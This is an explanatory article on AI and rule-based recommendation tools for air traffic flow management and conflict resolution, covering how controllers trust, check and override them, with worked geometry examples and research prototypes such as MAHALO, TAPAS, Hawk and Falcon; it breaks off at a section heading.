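# AI route recommendations in air traffic control: how controllers come to trust, check and override them

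## Who decides an aircraft's route, and what does a recommendation system add?

Air traffic management organises flights through shared airspace. It includes deciding which areas are open and to whom, matching traffic to capacity, and air traffic control, the minute-by-minute work of keeping aircraft apart. People make most of the decisions, and for decades they have had software that shows where aircraft are and predicts where they will be. A recommendation system also proposes a response to the prediction, such as a different route, heading, level or speed, or a delay on the ground. Some of these systems follow hand-written rules or search for a good solution by conventional optimisation. Others are learned systems, which use a model that engineers fitted to data or trained by trial and error. With either kind, a person may accept, change or reject the recommendation.

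The software helps only if the controller accepts sound advice and rejects wrong advice, which is difficult. Many researchers have hoped that showing the system's reasoning would help people tell the difference. Whether it does depends a good deal on the person and how long they have to decide.

Controllers, traffic managers and dispatchers do different jobs, though outsiders tend to confuse them. The controller instructs aircraft and keeps them safely apart within a sector, a block of airspace under one controller or a small team. The traffic manager balances demand against capacity across sectors and airports, hours or a day ahead, but never separates aircraft. The dispatcher works for the airline and plans the flight's route.

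### One flight, from the day before to cruise

Before a flight leaves Madrid for Warsaw, traffic managers work on its path at the Network Manager Operations Centre in Brussels, run by the intergovernmental body EUROCONTROL, and at flow management positions in the control centres along the way. According to the *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), they spend the six days before a flight comparing forecast traffic with the capacity of each sector to find mismatches. Each sector has an agreed number of entries per rolling hour, above which they consider intervening. A hotspot is a sector and period in which predicted traffic exceeds declared capacity by a set margin, which varies with the system. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues tested two machine-learning prototypes with Spanish operational staff and set the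 threshold at 110% of capacity.

Traffic managers can find more capacity, for instance by splitting a busy sector in two, send flights through airspace that has room, or keep them at a lower level. If that is not enough, they apply a regulation, which caps the number of flights entering a place per hour and makes the rest wait. Airlines and control centres discuss these measures together. When they cannot agree on a regulation, the local flow management position decides for its own area, while the Network Manager remains responsible for measures that affect several areas. The plan for the next day goes out at around 17:00 UTC in winter. Traffic managers have hours to work on it before then, and they can simulate a measure before they commit to it.

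Suppose the plan puts a regulation on a sector over Germany that the Warsaw flight will cross. The flight plan the dispatcher files counts as the request for a slot. A program named CASA (Computer Assisted Slot Allocation) builds the slot list by set priority rules. A four-hour regulation at 28 flights an hour yields 112 slots about two minutes apart. CASA first fills them in the order flights would have reached the sector, with a priority factor to settle competing claims. At 08:00, two hours before the aircraft should leave its stand, CASA sends the airline and the tower a calculated take-off time. If that time is later than planned, the aircraft waits out the difference, called a ground delay, at the airport instead of in the air outside a full sector.

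American traffic managers use the same idea for crowded airports. In a ground delay program, they hold aircraft at their departure airports until the arrival airport can take them, according to the *Ground Delay Program (GDP)* page from NBAA, a business aviation association. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* procedures, each aircraft's departure time is calculated from its arrival slot and estimated time en route.

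The dispatcher must now decide, in less time than before, whether to accept the delay or file a route around the regulated sector. A traffic manager's reroute also goes through the airline, since Pierre defines it as requiring the operator to file another route or level. If the reroute is only a proposal, the dispatcher may decline it. Some regulations also have a delay threshold. If the Warsaw flight's delay exceeds it, the system suspends the flight and holds a provisional slot for 20 minutes. If the dispatcher has not confirmed by 08:20, the slot goes to another flight. CASA checks every minute for an earlier slot. From 09:00 the dispatcher can mark the flight as critical, which signals urgency but does not guarantee an earlier departure, according to OPSGROUP, a membership group for flight operations staff. An airline may do this for at most 5% of its regulated flights in a day, up to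 a maximum of 20 flights.

Once the aircraft is flying, controllers decide its route. Their instructions are mandatory (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*), and they can turn the aircraft, change its level or speed, or send it direct to a point further along its route. Controllers in neighbouring sectors agree where and at what level it will pass from one sector to the next. They must always preserve the separation minimum, the least distance the rules allow between two aircraft. In en-route airspace this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either is enough. A conflict is a predicted loss of that minimum. The closest point of approach is the smallest distance there will be between two aircraft if both carry on as predicted.

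A controller has minutes to resolve a conflict and can spend only seconds of that time reading about it, because the other aircraft in the sector need attention too. The conflict prototype that Valle and colleagues tested projected each flight 10 minutes ahead and refreshed its proposals every 30 seconds. Two jets meeting head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they are 160 miles apart ten minutes before they meet, and they close 5 miles in under 20 seconds. Most conflicts develop more slowly. An old US formula for the number of aircraft a sector could take allowed 36 seconds of a controller's time for each one. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* replaced it with a calculation based on workload.

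### What a poor recommendation costs

If flow software recommends an unnecessary regulation, the Warsaw flight waits 25 minutes for a sector that had room, some passengers miss connections, and capacity is wasted, but no aircraft come closer together. If the software misses a real hotspot, too many flights reach the sector at once and its controllers have a difficult hour. They can still see every aircraft and can slow, hold or turn the ones that do not fit, while traffic managers reduce the flow behind them. A poor flow recommendation therefore usually causes delay and extra workload. The FAA's alert for busy sectors reflects the same view. The threshold in its *Monitor Alert Parameter* procedure alerts staff that efficiency may suffer, and controllers, supervisors and traffic managers share responsibility for responding.

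This comfort has a limit, because a large enough flow error reduces the margin controllers need to catch everything else. Flow management exists partly to protect controllers from overload, which Pierre defines as a controller's report of having handled more traffic than they considered safe.

Far fewer safeguards stand between a poor conflict recommendation and harm. If the software proposes a turn that will leave 4 miles between two aircraft where the rules require 5, and the controller issues it, the remaining safeguards are the controller's own second look and then an automatic alarm that leaves very little time to act. Other faults can take longer to appear. The things that Valle and colleagues say may erode controllers' trust include solutions that lead to more complex problems later and solutions that never tell the aircraft when to resume its planned route.

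NATS, the UK air traffic provider that wrote the 2026 paper with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, teaches new controllers a fail-safe technique that goes beyond the minimum standard. Each instruction should, as far as possible, keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. A recommendation that works only if the controller remembers to tell one aircraft to climb three minutes later would not meet that standard. Traffic managers have time to reconsider and a controller downstream, so results from them are weak evidence of how controllers will fare with conflict advice.

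### Showing, proposing and acting

Tools also differ in how much they take over. The scale commonly used in Europe comes from the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), the EU's plan for modernising air traffic management. The names for the person's role come from the Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
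| 0, low automation | Gathers, exchanges and analyses information | Takes every decision and carries it out |
| 1, decision support | Offers several options, or the range of workable ones | Chooses and acts ("enhanced decision-maker") |
| 2, resolution support | Proposes the best solution and carries it out after approval | Approves it or substitutes another ("director") |
| 3, conditional automation | Selects a solution and carries it out | Supervises, and overrides where needed ("supervisor") |
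| 4, confined automation | Decides and acts silently within a set scope, and asks for supervision outside it | Steps in when the software reaches its limits ("safeguarder") |

If two aircraft are going to pass 3 miles apart, a level 0 tool marks the conflict. A level 1 tool lists turns that would resolve it, and a level 2 tool proposes one turn and transmits it once the controller agrees. Levels 1 and 2 cover recommendations in the ordinary sense, and the controller keeps full authority at both. At level 3, the software transmits the turn unless the controller stops it, so a distracted controller can approve a turn by default.

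A trial "at level 2" may describe either of two divisions of labour, depending on which edition of the plan it uses. In Valle and colleagues' account, which is based on the 2020 edition, the person still initiates every action at level 2. In the 2025 edition, the software carries out the approved solution at that level.

Europe is near the bottom of the scale and officially expects to stay there for some years. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's targets are level 0 by 2030, level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight only, level 4 by 2045. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, after more than five decades of research, no system in operation automates the controller's decision. The tools in use identify potential conflicts and predict flight paths, but the controller still has to work out what to do. The nearest thing they could find was ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that was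 not yet in operation and that relies on heuristics (hand-made problem-solving rules) rather than learning. They put much of the blame on academic researchers, who in their view simplify the task to suit the technique and end up solving a different problem.

Their account probably slightly overstates its point about suggestions. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes controllers in 2025 as getting "limited support" from conflict detection and resolution tools, and a resolution tool must suggest something. The two accounts are compatible on the main point, that the controller makes the decision.

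Traffic managers, by contrast, already work with a system, CASA, that assigns delays automatically. Those in the Spanish trials regarded it as a black box that they trusted because it solved the imbalances. Newer planning software such as the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, an AI planning layer with initial operations set for autumn 2026, also leaves separation to controllers.

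### Trust, reliance and two ways to fail

Trust is a person's attitude to a system, while reliance is whether they act on its output. The two often go together, but not always. A controller who thinks poorly of a tool may still follow it during a busy period, and one who likes it may still prefer their own solution. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a log of accepted and rejected recommendations, but a study that reports only one of these has not shown the other.

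Transparency is how far a system lets its user see what it is doing and why. Explanations are one of several ways to provide it. The Spanish conflict prototype had no component for explaining its choices, but it displayed the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the separation at the closest point of approach and a ranked list of possible instructions. Conformance is how closely a recommendation matches what the individual controller would have done. (Controllers also use the word for whether an aircraft is following its clearance.) High conformance does not prove that a recommendation is good, because the software and the controller can make the same mistake, and an unfamiliar solution may be safe.

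Appropriate reliance means accepting sound recommendations and rejecting flawed ones. A controller who rejects a sound recommendation has spent time reading it and must spend more devising an alternative, so the tool adds work. A traffic manager who dismisses a correct warning may let a hotspot build. Following a flawed recommendation when resolving a conflict can lead to a loss of separation between aircraft. A remedy for one kind of error can easily worsen the other. Anything that makes a tool more persuasive will reduce wrongful rejections, but it will also lead users to accept more flawed recommendations unless it helps them recognise the flaws.

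An acceptance rate doesn't show whether a controller rejected the right recommendations. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 5 are flawed. One controller rejects all 5 flawed ones and, out of caution, 5 sound ones. Another accepts all 5 flawed ones but rejects 10 sound ones because they look unfamiliar. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, and an experimenter can tell their performance apart only by knowing in advance which recommendations were flawed.

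## How does the software arrive at a recommended route or delay?

Most recommendation tools predict where each aircraft will be, search the predictions for a conflict or hotspot, generate changes that might remove it, and then rank those changes. The early steps are mostly geometry and counting. The tools differ most in how they rank changes, because several are usually safe and the developers must decide what makes one better than another.

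### Finding the problem

The software starts with each aircraft's flight plan and radar track. The conflict-detection prototype that Valle and colleagues tested in Spain first checks whether an aircraft is following its plan. If so, the software projects it along the planned route; if not, the projection allows for the deviation. The software then looks for pairs of aircraft whose projected paths would bring them closer together than the separation minimum.

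For two aircraft flying straight at the same level and at constant speed, this takes a short calculation. Let r be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v its relative velocity. The time until the closest point of approach (CPA) is

t* = −(r·v) / |v|²

and the distance between the aircraft at that moment is

|r + v t*|

A negative time means that the aircraft have already passed their closest point.

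Suppose one aircraft is flying east and another north, both at 480 knots, and each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. In nautical miles and minutes, the northbound aircraft's relative position is (40, −40) and its relative velocity is (−8, 8). So r·v is −640 and |v|² is 128, and the aircraft will be closest in 640/128 = 5 minutes. The distance between them will then be zero, so they will collide unless someone acts.

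If the northbound aircraft turns left, it will pass behind the other. A turn of 10 degrees leaves about 4.9 miles between them, just short of the 5-mile minimum. A 15-degree turn leaves about 7.4 miles and a 20-degree turn about 9.8. After a two-minute wait, each aircraft is 24 miles from the crossing, and the smallest sufficient turn has grown from just over 10 degrees to about 17.

The northbound aircraft could also turn right and pass in front, the eastbound one could turn instead, or one of them could change level by 1,000 feet. Controllers may disagree about which option is best.

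The calculation also assumes instant turns and exact speeds. If the eastbound aircraft flies 10 knots slower than predicted, the 15-degree turn still leaves 6.9 miles between the aircraft, but a turn calculated to leave exactly 5 miles leaves only about 4.5. Controllers who add a margin are allowing for errors like this, and software that looks for the smallest deviation will tend to remove the margin unless its developers build one in.

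*Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings* (Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the flow prototype from the same Spanish trials, part of the TAPAS research project. The software turns each flight plan into a list of sectors with entry and exit times. To find hotspots, it counts the flights entering each sector in an hour, then moves the hour forward by 20 minutes and counts again.

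Suppose a sector has a capacity of 40 entries an hour, so that a hotspot begins above 44, and 47 flights are due between 10:00 and 11:00. Delaying three of them until just after 11:00 removes the hotspot in that hour. But those three still count in the hour from 10:20 to 11:20, add to the load after 11:00, and reach every later sector late, so the delay can create another hotspot at a later time or in another sector.

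### The menu of possible changes

Software can recommend only the changes that its developers let it consider. The full range of options is large, as Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*. Controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees, which makes 72 directions, and can choose from about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. The number of combinations multiplies when there are two aircraft to move.

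Developers therefore limited the actions the software could suggest. The Spanish conflict prototype could suggest turning an aircraft by 10 or 20 degrees, changing its speed by 7 knots, moving it one step up or down in level, or sending it direct to a later point on its plan. A machine-learning model chose among these actions and decided how long each should last. It was trained on flight plans, radar tracks and controllers' instructions from Barcelona's en-route sectors in 2019, and it ranked the candidates by how likely they were to solve the conflict.

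In the crossing example, a single 10-degree turn from that menu is slightly too small. An 11-degree turn would be enough, but the software would have to propose 20 degrees, a second turn or some other change. A controller might reasonably wonder why the software proposed such a large turn, and the reason would be the menu's limited options rather than the traffic.

### Copying what controllers did

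Software can reflect controllers' preferences by imitating their past solutions. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe how the European research project MAHALO did this. Controllers in Italy and Sweden first worked through 36 short exercises without advice, solving six scenarios six times each. Each exercise had two aircraft at the same level on course to meet. The researchers rotated the scenarios so the controllers would not recognise them.

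The learned part is a convolutional neural network, a type of model that finds patterns in images. Its input is a picture of 128 by 64 pixels showing the headings and speeds open to an aircraft, with the headings that would cause a conflict marked as no-go zones. Its output is one of 16 labels, each standing for a range of heading changes to the left or right. On each side, the first range covers turns of 1 to 10 degrees, and the other seven are 5 degrees wide and extend to 45 degrees. If a controller turned aircraft A 15 degrees to the right, the researchers labelled that solution "aircraft A, 11–15 degrees". Training adjusted the network so that its labels matched the controller's choices as closely as possible.

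MAHALO's researchers wanted to train one network for each controller as well as one for the group, but only the group network learned well enough to use, because individual controllers had not supplied enough examples. The researchers therefore built the "personal" recommendations without a trained network, using consistent patterns in how each controller had solved the same conflict six times. The group networks were trained on 720 solutions for the Italian trial and 1,296, from both countries, for the Swedish one.

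Controllers did not always show a preference, even when they solved the same conflict six times. A few turned the same aircraft the same way each time and achieved a similar distance, but most varied the aircraft, the direction or the distance. An earlier experiment that Westin and colleagues cite trained a personal network for each of twelve novices, and the networks predicted best for the most consistent novices.

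The network is trained to match controllers' past choices. Its objective has no separate term for separation, distance flown or what happens in the next sector, so the network depends on the controllers having taken these into account. If they all made larger turns than necessary, a network that copied them perfectly would too. The labels also exclude climbs and speed changes, so the network cannot propose a climb even when most controllers would choose one. When controllers disagree, the group model represents the group less well.

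Its labels are also coarse. In the crossing example, a turn in the smallest range leaves between half a mile and 4.9 miles between the aircraft, which is too little. A turn in the next range, 11 to 15 degrees, leaves between 5.4 and 7.4 miles. Even when the label looks correct, the distance that the actual turn will produce needs a separate check. The most worrying error is probably a turn that looks familiar but does not suit the conflict, because the controller has less reason to check it again.

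### Tuning an avoidance rule

MAHALO also built a model that did not use the controllers' solutions. It starts from a geometric rule called modified voltage potential, which treats aircraft rather like electric charges. The rule calculates a change of heading as if other aircraft repelled the aircraft and its destination attracted it.

The rule needs settings, chiefly the distance to keep and how far ahead to act. MAHALO's developers chose them using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Q-learning estimates how much reward each choice will eventually bring in each situation, and updates the estimate as results come in. The software was rewarded for avoiding losses of separation and keeping the aircraft close to its original path. It learned how to adjust the rule, which still calculated the turn.

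The researchers called this the optimal model, but what counted as optimal changed between their two trials. In Italy, the model aimed for a CPA of 6.6 miles in one scenario and 7.7 in the other, and it gave its advice about 20 seconds into the exercise. In Sweden, it aimed for 10.7 and 10.5 miles in the same two scenarios and gave its advice after 96 to 114 seconds. The goals were the same in both trials, but the developers had offered the software different look-ahead times and distances to choose from, and it selected different values.

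A controller who normally leaves 7 miles would find the Italian version sensible and the Swedish one wasteful. The objective doesn't account for that preference or for whether the advice arrives at a busy moment, so the software is likely to make safe recommendations that the controller still wants to change. In the trials, preferred distance affected how controllers responded. Westin and colleagues concede that choosing labels and rewards still takes considerable artistry.

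Reinforcement learning can also control the aircraft directly, but Kent and colleagues note that such systems often make a stream of tiny corrections to heading or speed. Each correction may improve the score because the objective doesn't account for the number of instructions. A controller could not issue them all over the radio, and pilots would not want so many.

*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method for combining the software's small adjustments into normal instructions. During training, a penalty on frequent instructions leads the software to group these adjustments into short bursts. When the software is running, a separate program combines each burst into one instruction, so several small turns become a single larger one. In tests of sideways navigation, a system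 with five basic actions performed about as well as one trained with 37, and it issued far fewer instructions than a version that had the penalty but did not combine them.

### Rules and search

NATS's research partnership, Project Bluebird, has two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon, that do the controller's job in simulation. Hawk follows rules, Falcon uses optimisation to search for a good solution, and neither learns from data.

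In their account of testing the two agents, Carvell and colleagues say that Hawk's rules came from interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments on its exercises. A decision tree selects between two sets of rules. The main set keeps aircraft apart and resolves conflicts. The other is meant to shorten each aircraft's path and reduce the time it spends below its cruising level.

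Hawk has no numerical score for comparing two safe solutions, so its choice is only as good as its rules' coverage of the situation. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, recorded controllers' comments as they watched Hawk work. In one exercise, Hawk treated a slower aircraft ahead as a risk although the one behind was gaining by only 12 knots. At that rate it takes five minutes to close one mile, and the controllers thought the slower aircraft had never mattered. In another, Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when the aircraft could have resumed its own navigation.

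These errors are overly cautious, and they are easy to trace because somebody wrote the rule. It is harder to fix Hawk's inability to plan beyond its next instruction. A series of sensible instructions can still look like a plan to someone watching. Kent and colleagues warn that when rule-based agents of this kind use a standard manoeuvre, it can resolve the immediate conflict but create a worse one further along. After early criticism from assessors, Hawk's developers changed its logic to identify conflicts sooner and move aircraft into position in advance.

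Falcon plans each aircraft's whole journey through the sector as a series of points and levels. When an aircraft enters, Falcon looks for its most efficient plan and identifies the other aircraft that restrict that plan. It then identifies the aircraft that restrict those, and so on, and adjusts the whole group's plans together. The search method, CMA-ES, generates a batch of possible plans, keeps the better ones and uses them to guide the next batch. The plans improve over many rounds without anyone specifying how to solve a particular conflict.

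The developers made the agreed exit from the sector a constraint, so a plan must deliver the aircraft at the right place and level, and Falcon does this well. Beyond that, it searches for safe and efficient paths, and little in that search favours the orderly, repeatable techniques that controllers learn. An optimiser can produce a path that meets every numerical requirement but looks erratic on the radar and is awkward to put into standard radio phrases. Kent and colleagues see this as a general weakness of the approach, because the style that controllers expect is very difficult to express as a quantity to minimise.

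The choice of plan affects safety as well as style. The aircraft Falcon controlled never lost separation in its assessment, but assessors found several situations in which its instructions fell short of the fail-safe standard that NATS teaches. A plan optimised as a whole may depend on a second instruction arriving on time. If the objective measures only the distance between aircraft when nothing goes wrong, two plans can score equally well even though only one would keep the aircraft separated if the radio failed.

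Mallard, the rule-based agent that Kent and colleagues propose, simulates a solution before accepting it. It sorts conflicts into types according to the aircraft's relative headings, speeds and vertical movement, and each type has a ranked list of standard responses. For a head-on conflict, the preferred responses are a change of level or a move sideways. Mallard inserts the first response into the aircraft's plans and simulates the whole sector for up to an hour ahead, including variations in wind, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact. If a new conflict appears, it tries to solve that too. After three fixes in a row without success, it goes back and tries a different response. If every response fails, it uses cautious vertical separation.

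Mallard accepts the first complete plan that passes, which may not be the shortest or the one a controller would prefer. It also relies on a future airspace design in which aircraft follow fixed parallel lanes, so it has far fewer manoeuvres to consider. Its tests so far are preliminary and use simplified traffic. Its reasoning is unusually easy to follow, though, because each instruction comes from a ranked list, written by experts, of named responses to particular types of conflict. The list can be wrong, but a controller can see which entry the agent used.

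### Thousands of flights choosing their own delays

The TAPAS flow system instead plans a full day of traffic over Spain, with a software agent for each of more than 6,500 flights. The agents work through the day in 10-minute steps. At each step, an agent may add up to 10 minutes to its flight's ground delay, until the flight takes off or reaches its maximum delay. The software then recalculates the traffic in every sector, and the agents choose again. A 14-minute delay therefore takes at least two steps to build up.

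Each agent mostly receives information about its own flight: the delay so far, the sectors on its route, the minutes in each, its take-off time and the hotspots it will meet. *XDQN* (2023) describes a related system that uses 81 such variables for the same task. A neural network estimates the future reward from each of the eleven choices, and the agent usually picks the one with the highest estimate. All the agents share one network, so developers do not have to train thousands.

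The reward is short enough to give in full. At each step, a flight that is in no hotspot receives

C − D / Dmax

and a flight that is in at least one hotspot receives

−K × T / Tmax

Here D is the flight's delay so far and Dmax is its maximum delay. T is the number of minutes the flight will spend in hotspots, and Tmax is the length of the longest flight that day. C and K are positive constants. Agents therefore learn to get out of hotspots first and then to keep delay down.

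The agents try many solutions, but few are good. Kravaris and colleagues had to make the training program revisit the most informative experiences more often. Without this change, the system assigned unnecessary delays even with only five flights.

Kravaris and colleagues tested the system on three very busy days in July 2019. They also give figures for the regulations that traffic managers applied on those days, but warn that these are not directly comparable with the system's results.

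| Day in July 2019 | Hotspots at the start | Left after actual regulations | Left by TAPAS | Actual average delay per flight | TAPAS average delay per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 100 | 99 | 38.4 | 3.3 minutes | 13.0 minutes |
| 8 July | 79 | 81 | 4.6 | 2.9 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| 14 July | 92 | 74 | 4.8 | 2.7 minutes | 10.7 minutes |

The TAPAS hotspot figures are averages over many runs. The system removed far more hotspots than the actual regulations did, but with about four times the delay. Traffic managers normally leave many hotspots for colleagues to resolve on the day, when forecasts are better and some hotspots may have disappeared. TAPAS tries to clear them in advance, so part of the extra delay may come from solving problems that would never have occurred.

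The average also does not show how unevenly the delay is spread. Most flights had little or no delay, but those delayed by at least five minutes waited 44 to 56 minutes on average, depending on the day. One flight in the researchers' examples built up 100 minutes of delay in 23 separate additions. The project wanted to avoid concentrating the delay on a few flights, but the reward has no term for fairness, and each agent's reward counts only its own delay. It also treats a flight full of connecting passengers the same as one that could easily wait. Staff in the trials had a related concern, that the software must not favour particular airlines or countries.

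Another gap in the formula is that a flight's reward does not depend on its delay while the flight remains in a hotspot. If a sector is overloaded for hours, an agent can keep adding delay to get the flight out of the hotspot, and that delay does not reduce the reward until the flight is out. This probably helps to explain why operators in the trials found that the solutions worked well for light and moderate overloads but produced very high delays for heavy or prolonged ones. Traffic managers would normally change the sectors as well in such cases, but TAPAS could only apply measures to flights.

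One of those measures is a simple form of rerouting in which the software caps a flight's level so that it passes beneath a congested sector. The software chooses among plans that it ranks by how smoothly the aircraft climbs and descends. Level capping was possible for relatively few flights, and used alone it left 77 of the 92 hotspots on 14 July. When the agents chose their levels first and then their delays, average delay that day fell from 10.7 to 8.1 minutes, with about the same number of hotspots remaining.

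The delays in a joint solution are also difficult to separate. Agents choose delays in response to one another, so a flight may wait because of a hotspot that appeared only after other flights were delayed. When operators accepted only some of the proposed delays, those did not always work. CASA, by contrast, regulates each congested area without considering how the delays will affect other areas, so it can miss solutions that depend on the whole network.

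A trained model may need further training before it works well on a new day. Kravaris and colleagues trained a model on five busy days and then tested it on 14 July, which was not in the training data. It left 23.7 hotspots, compared with 4.8 for the model they had trained on that day's traffic. Another 500 simulated runs of the new day reduced the number to 5.0. The system is therefore practical only if there is time to retrain it on the next day's traffic and the forecast used for retraining is reasonably accurate.

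Other work on flow management tries to fill some of these gaps. *Locally generalised multi-agent reinforcement learning for demand and capacity balancing* describes agents intended to work directly on new traffic in the region where they were trained. It also adds a cooperation setting to the reward, which changes how much an agent considers other flights and therefore how the delay is shared. This is better than leaving fairness to chance, but someone still has to choose the setting, and airlines that lose out will want to know who chose it. Researchers have proposed a similar approach for ground delay programs, with an objective that includes total delay, controllers' workload and fairness between airlines.

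Even with better objectives, the software can miss things that affect a day's traffic. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* lists causes of reduced sector capacity such as military activity, bad weather, equipment failures, strikes and staff shortages, some of which come with little warning. TAPAS takes the sectors and their capacities as given. If a storm cuts a sector's capacity from 40 flights an hour to 25 and nobody updates the figure, the software will find no hotspot there and won't delay flights to relieve it.

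## How are recommendations shown, and how much explanation do controllers use?

If the software recommends a 15-degree left turn for the northbound aircraft in the crossing example, the controller might see it as a line on the radar screen, a row in a table on a second monitor, or a sentence of text. The display might show only the turn, or it might also show the distance the turn will leave between the aircraft, the alternatives, or why the software chose it. Each addition helps the controller check the turn but adds to what they have to read.

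Researchers often call both a recommendation's predicted effect and its derivation "explanation", but the two are useful for different things. The predicted effect of this turn is a closest point of approach of 7.4 miles, which a controller can compare with the 5-mile minimum in a second or two. The derivation is how the software came to prefer the turn. If the software had proposed 10 degrees instead, the controller could see at once that the predicted 4.9 miles was below the minimum, while an account of the network's inner workings might still look reasonable. However, the predicted effect comes from the same forecast as the recommendation, so it shares the same errors.

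### On the radar screen or beside it

Controllers don't like looking away from the radar. The TAPAS conflict prototype, which Valle and colleagues tested in Spain, first appeared on a second screen. The team later moved it onto the radar screen, and the controllers found the change very useful.

Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues heard a similar request while designing CODA, a digital assistant for en-route controllers (*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, 2026). CODA handles routine tasks such as straightforward coordination but does not help resolve conflicts, so its lessons apply only partly to conflict advice. Controllers in the workshops wanted a link to the radar screen and a symbol beside any value the assistant had changed. The designers broadly agree, but point out that close integration adds clutter, complicates certification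 and may make controllers lose track of which information comes from the assistant. They would put short cues beside the aircraft or task concerned and keep the detail elsewhere.

A CODA cue appears automatically when the assistant proposes or makes a change. It covers what changed, which flight is affected, why now, what will happen next and what the controller can do about it. The controller can open a fuller explanation if needed. Eight expert controllers, all instructors, gave their opinions of the design across the three workshops. The workshops did not measure whether the cues improved understanding.

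A recommendation can also go out of date while the controller reads it. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe a conflict tool that recalculates its proposals after 30 seconds. It tests each manoeuvre starting immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and counts it as conflict-free only if it avoids conflict at all three start times. The tool uses conventional calculation, but it supports a wider assistant that includes AI.

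In the crossing example, an 11-degree turn leaves 5.4 miles between the aircraft if made at once and 5.2 after a 15-second delay, but only 4.9 after 30 seconds. A controller who spent half a minute reading the reasons for that turn would issue it too late for it to work.

### Showing which options are safe

The solution space diagram shows the velocities available to the selected aircraft, between its minimum and maximum speeds. The aircraft is at the centre, and each point around it represents a velocity. The point's direction from the centre gives the heading, and its distance gives the speed. Red areas mark the velocities that would lead to a conflict. The software finds these areas by, in effect, repeating the closest point of approach (CPA) calculation for each candidate velocity.

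In the crossing example, the red area at 480 knots runs from about 10 degrees left of the northbound aircraft's heading to about 10 degrees right. If the aircraft kept its heading, it would have to slow to about 400 knots or accelerate beyond 570 to get out of the red. If it can fly only between 440 and 500 knots, the controller can see that a speed change won't be enough. The controller can also see, without reading a number, that a recommended heading just outside the red area leaves little margin.

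In *Solution Space Path Planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) compare this diagram with two related displays. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks conflict zones at their geographical positions along the aircraft's track. The travel space representation marks where a controller could safely place one extra waypoint before the aircraft rejoins its route. Allowing only one waypoint keeps the display readable, but the resulting route may be inefficient when several aircraft are in the way.

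According to Zou and colleagues, studies have found that such displays support controllers well but do not necessarily make traffic more efficient. Their own algorithm searches the same kind of space for routes with several waypoints. Its fastest version averaged 3.69 milliseconds per path in a Dutch sector, quick enough for a controller to try out alternatives on the screen. The researchers did not test whether controllers find the results easy to understand.

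According to TU Delft (2024), EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre introduced a display of this kind, LORD, for live traffic in March 2024. LORD, which builds on TU Delft's own research, shows controllers which actions are safe and which are unsafe, and leaves the choice to them. It is not a machine-learning system.

A red area marking a predicted conflict appears to have an exact boundary, even though the forecast is uncertain. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy note in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* that medium-term conflict detection usually ignores uncertainty in how aircraft will move, and they propose a display of conflict areas that accounts for it.

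The MAHALO project used the solution space diagram to explain recommendations. Westin and colleagues gave controllers three versions of the display. The simplest showed the recommended heading as a line. The second added the diagram, and the third also had a text explanation that included the software's target closest point of approach (CPA).

MAHALO's imitation network took as input an image of the same diagram the controller saw. The diagram could not show which part of that image had led to a particular turn. It explained the traffic, but the controller still had to judge the turn. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) write in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that the project chose this approach deliberately. They doubt that a controller needs to understand a neural network as its developer does.

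### Conflict tables and relevant aircraft

The TAPAS conflict display used a table that listed the aircraft in each conflict, their levels, the start and end of the conflict and any earlier instruction that had caused it. Red bars showed severity, which was the sum of two scores, one for how much of the required separation the aircraft would keep and one for how fast they were closing. Two aircraft closing slowly with very little separation could therefore have the same length of bar as two closing fast with separation just below the minimum. A second table listed the ranked instructions for each aircraft. Users could hide columns.

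Any single number for a conflict needs a rule for comparing miles with feet. The tool that Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe uses

severity = horizontal separation + vertical separation × (horizontal minimum / vertical minimum)

With minimums of 5 miles and 1,000 feet, a vertical gap of 500 feet scores 2.5, the same as a horizontal gap of 2.5 miles. A lower score means a closer encounter. Without this scaling, 500 feet would count as 0.08 miles, and the vertical gap would largely determine which point was identified as the closest.

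Procter and colleagues chose a more selective display for Hawk and Falcon, the rule-based and optimising agents from Project Bluebird. It puts a box around the selected aircraft and coloured circles around others that restrict what that aircraft can safely do. A scrolling list in the corner shows current and recent instructions. Falcon's display also draws its planned paths as magenta lines, but Hawk's doesn't because Hawk has no such plan.

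The circles let a controller see whether the software has left out an aircraft that matters, or is responding to one that doesn't, before considering the instruction. The planned paths show what the software would do, but the controllers found that Falcon's paths gave them a lot to interpret.

### Explaining the network itself

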